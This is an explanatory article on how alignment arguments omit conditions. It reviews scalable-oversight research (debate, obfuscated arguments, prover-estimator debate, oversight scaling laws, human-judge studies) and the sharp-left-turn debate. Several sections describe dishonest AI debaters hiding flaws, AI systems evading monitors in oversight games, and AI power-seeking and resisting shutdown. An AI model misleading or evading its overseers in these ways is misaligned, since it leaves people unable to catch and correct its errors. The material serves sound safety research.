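# Invariance Claims in AI Alignment Arguments and the Variables They Omit

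## What is an invariance claim, and how can it omit a variable?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Much of the work concerns language models, AI models that learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarize it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or rewards. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Oversight is the checking and correction of an AI's work by people or other AI systems.

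Alignment researchers often have to reason about systems that do not exist yet, so they argue from what they can observe in current ones. In many of these arguments, they claim that some property will hold no matter how something else changes.

One reassuring argument of this kind is that oversight will keep working as AI systems become more capable, because checking work is usually easier than producing it. A reader can follow a proof they would never have found, and a judge can weigh the testimony of two experts without being an expert. If the same is true of AI, people, or weaker AI systems acting for them, can keep catching the errors of systems more capable than themselves.

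The argument from instrumental convergence, by contrast, is alarming. Whatever final goal an AI has, it will usually achieve more of that goal with money, computing power and protection from being switched off, so almost any goal leads to power-seeking.

The oversight argument omits each reviewer's workload, and the power-seeking argument omits the AI's circumstances, such as whether people keep shutting it down and replacing it. Either omission might be harmless, but we can't tell from the arguments as they stand.

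### The form of the claim

Both arguments assert that *for every X, P holds*. P is the property of interest, such as effective oversight. X is the varied factor, which supposedly makes no difference to P. It is the AI's capability in the argument about oversight and its goal in the argument about power. "Invariance claim" is this reference's own label for an assertion of that form, not an established term.

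An invariance claim is a statement made in an argument, and it may be true or false. This differs from a related technical use of "invariance" as a goal of training. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in that sense, to mean that a model should behave consistently across contexts. The method takes contexts with verifiable answers as fixed anchors and trains the model's open-ended behavior to match them.

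Invariance claims are seldom true without conditions. The full form is *for every X, P holds, provided Z stays within certain limits*. If someone states only that P holds for every X, Z is the omitted variable. The range of the claim is the set of values of X and Z for which someone has shown that P holds.

Some proposals state their Z openly. *Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims to give quantitative safety guarantees by combining a world model, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that these guarantees remain conditional on the chosen specification and world model, and that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in open and changing environments. The two papers therefore disagree about Z, namely how good a world model anyone can build.

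### A worked example

Take an invented case. A company has reviewers check an AI's work, and P is the property that they catch at least 90 percent of its errors. Suppose that the true relation is

detection rate (percent) = 95 + 0·X − 20·Z

where X is the AI's capability and Z is the amount of work per review. The company counts Z from the small amount it uses in its tests, so every test has Z = 0. The zero in front of X means that capability as such has no effect on detection.

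The company tests increasingly capable models and gives the reviewers the same short piece of work each time. The reviewers catch 95 percent of the errors in every test. The company concludes that oversight works however capable the AI becomes, and deploys the models. But more capable models produce more work, and the company hires no more reviewers. The load on each review grows by half a unit for every unit of capability, so Z = 0.5·X, and the catch rate becomes 95 − 20·(0.5·X), or 95 − 10·X.

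| Capability (X) | Detection with Z at 0 | Detection with Z = 0.5·X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | 95% | 75% |

"Capability has no effect with Z fixed" and "capability has no effect overall" are different claims. Moving from X = 1 to X = 2 changes nothing if Z is fixed, at 0 or any other value, but overall it lowers the outcome by ten percentage points. The tests supported the first claim, but the company needed the second to decide whether to deploy the next model.

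The formula also gives the fuller form of the claim: reviewers catch at least 90 percent of errors at every level of capability, provided Z is at most 0.25, because 95 − 20·Z is then at least 90. In the company's actual use, Z exceeds 0.25 as soon as X passes 0.5.

Whether work per review grows with capability is an empirical question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes oversight as a combination of understanding a process and exercising control over it, and distinguishes how much oversight a process needs, how much an organization can provide, and how much it achieves. On that analysis, automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. An organization with ample capacity may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. In the invented company, an AI that took over part of the reviewing could make Z fall as X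 rises, and detection would then improve with capability.

### Four ways to omit a variable

The simplest way to miss Z is to keep it the same in every test. Work per review never changed, so the company's results contain no information about its effect. A coefficient of −20, 0 or +20 on Z would have produced the same 95 percent. If the company then ran every model with Z at 1, detection would be 75 percent at all levels of capability. Capability would still make no difference, but oversight would fall short of the 90 percent mark at every level.

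Z may also change when X changes, as it does in the right-hand column of the table. This problem is very common with language models, because large and small models often differ in their later training as well as in size. *aiXamine* (2026) tries to separate the two effects. It compares models within a family, which share an architecture and later training and differ only in size, and then compares models that share an architecture but were fine-tuned differently. Safety generally improved with size, but with diminishing returns beyond about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the method of later training mattered more than size did. This approach relies on the assumption that each family's developer used the same training recipe at every size, but it is still much better than simply comparing large models with small ones.

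In other cases, Z changes the size of X's effect. Suppose the company's true relation had been 95 − 10·X·Z. When Z is 0, the tests again show 95 percent detection at every X. When Z is 1, detection is 85 percent at X = 1 and 75 percent at X = 2, the same figures as in the table but for a different reason. Even the claim that capability has no effect when Z is fixed is then false, except at Z = 0, the only value the company tested. Keeping the workload steady would have solved the problem under the original formula, but under this one the workload must also be very small.

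*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that the kind of task can be an omitted variable. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker one. At a 400-point gap in general capability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7 percent in a debate game and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates declined further against stronger systems. Someone who had studied only debate would have been far more optimistic about oversight at a 400-point gap.

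The measurement can also be at fault. The company cannot count errors that nobody notices, so suppose it plants known errors in the AI's work and records how many the reviewers find. As the AI becomes more capable, its own errors may grow subtler while the planted ones stay crude. The measured detection rate then stays at 95 percent while the real rate falls. P no longer holds, but further testing with the same planted errors would not reveal this. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, describes one way this can happen.

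### False claims and unstated ranges

Read literally, "for every X, P holds" also covers every value of a variable Z that it doesn't mention, so it is false if P fails at even one of those values. People rarely mean it so literally. Someone who says that oversight works however capable the AI becomes may have in mind a rested reviewer with one short document. The claim may be true under those conditions, but it doesn't state them.

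An invariance claim can also be false outright, rather than true only within an unstated range. Suppose the company's detection rate were 95 − 10·X with Z at 0. Detection would then fall as capability rose even under the test workload, so restricting the claim to that workload would not make it true. The claim would have to be dropped, or at least replaced with a much weaker one. A claim that is true within an unstated range needs that range stated, and then we have to ask whether real conditions will stay within it.

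A relationship may hold only for some values of X, just as it may hold only for some values of Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with Hooke's law. The force of a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it so far that it breaks.

In alignment, the claim that fine-tuning a model on harmless material leaves its safe behavior intact may omit the length of training. The claim seems plausible for material such as mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that it may be correct at the start. The first training steps can change the model in directions at right angles to the ones on which its safe behavior depends, and so have almost no effect on safety. But training follows a curved path, and the curvature bends later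 steps into those sensitive directions. The claim would then be true for a short stretch of training and false beyond it.

### Where the analysis comes from

Philosophers of science worked out much of this while studying explanation. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) proposed that a generalization can explain things without being a law, as long as it would still hold when someone changes the variables in it, at least within limits. The traditional view was that explanation requires exceptionless laws of nature, which biology and economics mostly lack. The set of changes under which a relation still holds is its domain of invariance. Woodward separates changes to the variables in the relation from changes to background conditions, which do not appear in it. In this report's terms, X appears in an invariance claim, and an omitted Z is usually a background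 condition.

Every generalization remains true under some changes. Woodward's example is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. It would still be true if Mars were elsewhere in its orbit or China had other leaders, but it would be false if someone added a penny to the pocket. Evidence that a claim held under many conditions is therefore weak support unless some of those conditions could plausibly have made it false.

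Woodward takes a more useful case from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure quite exactly how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, and use the result to control the car. The relation breaks down on a hill, in a headwind, or with dirty spark plugs. The engineering principles that govern the engine hold through all those changes, so they hold wherever the pedal relation does and also in conditions where it fails. We can make such comparisons even when nobody can list every condition on which a relation depends.

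Woodward also explains how to test whether X matters. The experimenter has to change X in a way that affects the outcome only through X and does not coincide with changes in the outcome's other causes. Effects that pass through something X causes still count as effects of X. In the detection example, the recorded rates of 95, 85 and 75 percent fit two explanations. If greater capability leads the company to load more work onto each review, then raising capability lowers detection by increasing the workload. But if capability and workload merely rose over the same years because the company was growing, raising capability alone would not change detection.

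The best-known example of a relation that stops holding when people rely on it comes from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the models economists used to compare government policies. Economists estimated relations from the economy's past behavior, then simulated new policies on the assumption that those relations would not change. Lucas objected that the relations reflect people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they expect.

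One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In the model that Lucas uses, sellers cannot tell at once whether a higher price reflects demand for their own product or a general rise in prices. They supply more when prices rise faster than they had expected. In simplified notation,

output = trend + k·(actual inflation − expected inflation).

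While people expect inflation of 2 percent, each extra point of inflation goes with k more output, and an economist with the data sees a stable trade-off. If the government tries to exploit it by keeping inflation at 5 percent, people come to expect 5 percent, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and output returns to its trend. Expected inflation is Z in this example. It stayed roughly constant in the historical data but began to move with X when policymakers deliberately changed X.

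In the same model, volatility changes the size of the effect. The number k is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If a more erratic policy then triples σ², the fraction drops to one quarter, because sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less.

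Forecasters can keep re-estimating a relation that drifts slowly, so Lucas concluded that a model may predict the next few quarters well and still be worthless for judging a change of policy. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, shows how such a relation can break, but not how much of any particular failure happened that way. Keynesian economists later looked for these shifts in behavior and questioned whether they explained the joint rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Similarly, someone who spots a missing variable in an argument about AI still has to find out whether it matters much.

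Within alignment, the closest forerunner is a short post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, on whether a proposal for a safe AI would keep working, or at least fail gracefully, as capabilities change. Garrabrant distinguishes three kinds of robustness:

- *Scaling up.* The proposal does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Suppose developers add restrictions so that the AI's best way of doing its task has a side effect they like. A more capable AI may find a way around the restrictions.
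- *Scaling down.* The proposal does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. An AI that takes only the actions its predicted humans would approve of may be safe if the predictions are perfect. With weaker predictions, the errors can multiply as the system stacks one predicted human on another.
- *Relative scale.* The proposal does not depend on the parts of a system being about equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, a suggester that pulls ahead may find plans that take advantage of the checker's weaknesses.

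Readers did not find all three equally pressing. In the discussion under the post, one reader thought relative scale was probably manageable, since a model is unlikely to be much better than it was one training step earlier. Another replied that when the two sides play different roles, training may improve one role faster than the other. In *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, the writer describes having always found scaling up obviously important but only recently coming to see the value of scaling down.

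In all three kinds, capability is what changes. Another comment under Garrabrant's post extends the idea to the many other properties of an AI system and its environment, asking of each whether alignment would survive a change in it. The commenter adds that the hard part is figuring out which properties deserve attention.

In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the philosopher Josh Knobe reports research suggesting that people think of possibilities more easily when they consider them good or right, over and above how probable they seem. He describes a society in which racism keeps dark-skinned people out of school, so that genes for dark skin are correlated with illiteracy. People are reluctant to say the genes cause illiteracy, because they readily imagine the same society without racism, even if they think such a change very unlikely. In a comment on the post, Woodward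 agreed that values influence which changes in background conditions people consider, but added that whether a relation would survive a given change does not depend on anyone's values.

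## Does oversight keep working as the overseen AI becomes more capable?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AI systems might use to supervise stronger AI systems. The hope is that oversight will keep working however capable the overseen AI becomes, which is an invariance claim.

The argument that oversight keeps working as AI becomes more capable starts from the premise that checking work is usually easier than producing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, cites this as a motivation for its work on supervising AI.

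AI can also help the checker. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI reviews it. The second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

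People might be able to supervise a far more capable AI indirectly. They could check a system slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trust it, use it to check the next, more capable one.

### Debate and its theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The debaters earn rewards for winning, so if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, training should favor honesty.

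The judge saves effort because the debaters focus only on the part of an argument they disagree about. Suppose an argument has a million steps. One debater splits it in half, the other picks the half that they claim contains a mistake, and they split that half again. After about 20 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this idea precise. In the original result, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE with the help of two debaters. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report extending this result to the larger class NEXP by letting each debater cross-examine the other. The judge could then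 rely on arguments exponentially longer than anything a person could read.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that, but they hoped that AI systems would have learned shortcuts that worked as well. After running debates between people, they came to think this hope was too optimistic.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

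In those debates, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. They will almost certainly challenge a range that contains no factor, and so lose the debate.

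A judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments, without such an obvious giveaway, for all the physics questions they were studying. In their method, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can always reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

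Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose a failure. If a single bad step would ruin a 1,000-step argument, checking ten steps at random finds that step 1 percent of the time. If it takes at least 300 bad steps to ruin the argument, ten checks will find a bad one in a ruined argument about 97 percent of the time. So whether debate works depends on how fragile the argument is, which the general claim about oversight omits.

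One response is to avoid splitting the argument. The method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires only modest computing power from an honest debater, but each debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting and changes what the second debater has to do. It works as follows:

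1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument for that answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. It doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

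The prover predicts whether the estimator's probability for a claim is too high or too low. It gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right, and loses reward in the same proportion if it is wrong. At the last level, a human verdict determines the error. At earlier levels, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims.

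Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

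However, a dishonest estimator could attack an honest argument in the same way, by slightly lowering every probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε when the true answers to its subclaims are replaced with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. A small ρ means that the argument tolerates small errors.

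Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof whose 20 steps must all be correct has a ρ of 20, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to a 20 percent doubt about the conclusion.

The computing power the estimator needs to separate honest from dishonest provers also depends on stability. It grows with ρ^(2(d+1)), where d is the number of levels. With two levels and everything else equal, raising ρ from 4 to 20 multiplies the bound on computing power by about 15,600.

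If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since an honest estimator can still beat false arguments on average. That is an advantage over the earlier protocols. But a developer who needs an answer to a question that has only unstable arguments would get no help from this kind of debate, and might go ahead without it.

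The proof also requires that the honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the estimator's strategy can use the prover's abilities. The guarantee would not cover a prover much more capable than its estimator. The theorem also assumes that human judgment at the last level is correct. The exact definition of stability matters too. The first version of the main theorem had an error in that definition, which three additional authors found and fixed for the July 2026 revision.

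### How much each side gains from capability

The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures how this gap affects oversight by pitting language models against each other in four games: a debate in which the judge is the overseer, a social deduction game, a game of inspecting code for hidden flaws, and a war game between an AI and its monitor.

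Each model gets one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an overseen system, E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1 time in 11, or about 9 percent.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. To measure general capability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They assumed that a model below some level of general capability cannot play a game at all, that a model above some higher level gains no more skill, and that skill rises in a straight line in between. The slope of that line, the points of skill gained per point of general capability, can differ between overseeing and evading oversight.

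An invented example shows why these slopes matter. Suppose that, at some starting level, an overseer and an overseen system would be equally skilled if they were equally capable. The overseen system stays 100 general points ahead while both improve by 400.

| Slope for overseer | Slope for overseen system | Success at the start | Success after both gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 36% |
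| 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 70% |

Oversight can hold steady, decline or improve even though the capability gap is the same throughout. Anyone who claims that oversight survives growing capability, or that it must fail, is therefore assuming something about the slopes.

The measured slopes varied a lot. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The pattern was much the same in the war game. In social deduction, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In code inspection, the overseen systems gained more, mainly because more of their attempts worked at all, not because the working ones were harder to detect.

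A favorable slope does not guarantee a high success rate. At a general gap of 400 points, step-by-step oversight with the number of steps that gives the best odds has a predicted success rate of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for social deduction, 10.0 percent for code inspection and 9.4 percent for the war game. The war game did worst even though its overseers gained more from capability, presumably because they started so far behind. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge can be right half the time by flipping a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

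*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises another doubt about the debate result. The questions stayed equally hard as the judges improved, so the better judges may have scored higher just because they knew more of the answers, without being any better at evaluating arguments. In real use, however, people would give more capable systems harder problems.

### Why chains of overseers compound errors

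In step-by-step oversight, each generation of AI supervises the next. The capability gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed. If there are ten independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10). To reach 95 percent overall, each step would need about a 99.5 percent chance.

More steps therefore help only up to a point. Suppose both slopes are 1, the overseer has a 200-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer.

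| Steps | Gap per step, less the overseer's advantage | Success per step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |

Two oversight steps work best, but only slightly better than one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proves that a single step is always best when neither side has an advantage at equal capability and both slopes are 1. Chains of several steps help most in games that already favor the overseer.

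The same arithmetic applies over time. If an organization repeats an oversight procedure that has a 5 percent chance of failing disastrously each time, the chance of having avoided disaster falls below half by the fourteenth use.

These figures come from lines fitted to single games, not from chains that anyone has run. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. But a mistake at one step might make another mistake more likely at the next, or a later overseer might catch it, and AI overseers that share blind spots could miss the same problem. The models were also following instructions to play the adversary, and a system that had learned during training to evade oversight might behave differently.

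### What the judge has to contribute

Debate may need a judge of some minimum ability, even if the capability gap between the debaters and the judge is fixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), using code, logic and math problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, and an equally strong critic chose whether to agree. After some rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct.

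The main comparison was with consultancy, in which one AI proposes a solution and then argues for it over several turns. In a simpler version, the judge sees the solution without the further arguments. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong solutions. In each pair, the judge is listed second, and B stands for billions of parameters.

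| Task | Models | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
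| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, mostly by helping judges reject wrong solutions. In the other three, the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. The gpt-oss math result is one of the five, but there the judge did just as well with the solution alone, so debate seems to have spared the judge some misleading persuasion without adding useful information.

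Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge is capable enough to verify the critic's reasoning. The weakest judges summarized the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

Even some of the capable judges may not have verified much. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. Rebuttals added almost nothing, which fits that suspicion.

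A commenter on the post objected that the setup was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, and no debater had to defend a falsehood. The researchers accepted the description and said they also want to test adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might reward judges merely for agreeing less often. In response, the researchers recalculated the results with a measure that scores any random guesser at zero, and all five gains remained. The study is good evidence that an AI critic can help a weaker AI judge on problems with definite answers, but it provides much less evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead.

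Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and drop the contest. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In standard debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux of their dispute, and each could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2 percent with debate.

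Those judges scored 57.0 percent when they read independent arguments from the two models, and did worse with debate. The better model in each pair, answering alone, scored 64.6 percent on average. Accepting that model's answers would have beaten every form of oversight in the study, although a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model to ask.

The judge had little to do in disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. In simplified form,

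accuracy ≈ P(both settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) · P(the judge then picks correctly).

If the models still disagree in at most 4 percent of cases, replacing a judge who guesses between the two answers with a perfect one raises accuracy by at most two percentage points. Jiang and colleagues present the judge's small effect as an advantage when judges are weak, but it also means that the result depends almost entirely on the models being honest and well calibrated. The researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

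Both studies found ways for a weak judge to benefit from stronger models that are trying to be right. Oversight also has to work when a model isn't trying to be right, and a judge who defers to such a model offers no protection.

### What people know that the model does not

In experiments with human judges, the judges' strategy is a further variable. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which suggested that even a simple conversation could serve as oversight. Participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

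Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and proposed a less impressive explanation for part of the result. They suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On factual questions, conversations that led to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and 3.6 compared with 5.8 in a replication. The researchers found no such relationship on reading comprehension questions. Harder factual questions could also have produced both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the difference in length doesn't prove their explanation.

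If the explanation is right, the benefit depends on people knowing answers that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 10 of the other 25. If the person overrules the model only on those 10, their joint score is 85. With a better model that answers 95 correctly, and a person who knows one of the remaining five answers, the same strategy gives a joint score of 96, so the gain from the person's help falls from 10 points to 1.

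Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know much about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75 percent of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. Accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent participants would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help on the questions the model had got wrong, but this finding was exploratory.

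Participants were right on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

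The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research. That group averaged 73 percent and the other group 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be productive, so better guidance might have helped more.

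Participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. The same pattern appeared among participants offered $15 for each correct answer. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, but the group is too small to show that people do better without the AI.

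In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress that their null results apply to the simple methods and settings they tested, and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They recommend that future experiments compare each method with plain deference to the model, and check whether it still works as the model becomes more capable and the problems become harder.

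## Does alignment get easier or harder as models grow?

How much oversight matters depends partly on whether models behave better or worse as they grow. Researchers have made general claims in both directions. Some argue that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that in situations unlike those in training, an AI's skills keep working but its good behavior breaks down. Others argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

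### Why capabilities might generalize further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the researcher Nate Soares predicts that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He argues that many kinds of training push AI systems toward general skill because they teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. But general skill can serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no equally strong force that pushes an AI's goal toward the one its developers intended.

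His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on more of their genes, but it gave them hunger and a desire for sex, not a desire to pass on genes. For a long time, those drives had much the same effect. Then people became capable enough to invent condoms, and learning about evolution did not make them want as many descendants as possible. Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews the reply that this history is not a failure, since humans have not died out and most of them still want children.

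*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the company Goodfire AI, explains the asymmetry with two examples. In the first, a quirk in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and a smart model can trace the error and fix it. In the second, flawed training teaches a model to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the desire to make people dependent, but no failed simulation will show that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

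This is a good reason to expect leftover flaws in an AI's values to persist once people stop correcting them, but a weaker reason for pessimism while developers can still find the flaws and retrain the model.

### Why alignment might generalize further

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) starts from the observation that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Byrnes gives an example: he doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. People can therefore teach an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet, and those preferences could still guide it after its abilities have grown well beyond their current level.

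Millidge points out that reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, are often a small component on top of a large language model. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss their values constantly. Uncertainty about values is also easier to handle than uncertainty about how to achieve something. An AI can assume an outcome is bad if it is unsure whether it is good, but it has to explore to find out how to achieve something.

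The small size of reward models shows only that judging requires little extra once a large model's capabilities are in place, because reward models draw on everything the large model has learned. It doesn't show that judging is simple in itself. Millidge also leaves several problems open, including which values to choose and how training instills them. When developers train a more powerful system directly against a reward model, the system may also find weaknesses in that reward model.

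### Alignment as a single quantity

The two sides are partly talking about different properties. Millidge argues mainly that AI systems will understand human values and judge outcomes well, while Soares worries about what they will pursue. Both could be correct, because an AI could be an excellent judge of right and wrong and still pursue something else. Soares says in advance that a model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not reassure him much.

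Byrnes traces another part of the dispute to how independently the AI works. If people stay involved as an AI discovers new options, they can say what they think of each one. But an AI that by itself comes up with ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them will keep reaching situations that nobody considered during training. Byrnes expects developers to build such systems eventually and leans toward pessimism.

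Even with those differences settled, "alignment gets harder" would still treat alignment as one quantity. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected published trends and found that they point in different directions, sometimes for the same risk. Here is a selection:

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer of them | Models trained on human feedback are harder to break, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters |
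| False answers | The largest models are the least truthful before further training | Larger models are more accurate when a prompt asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers |
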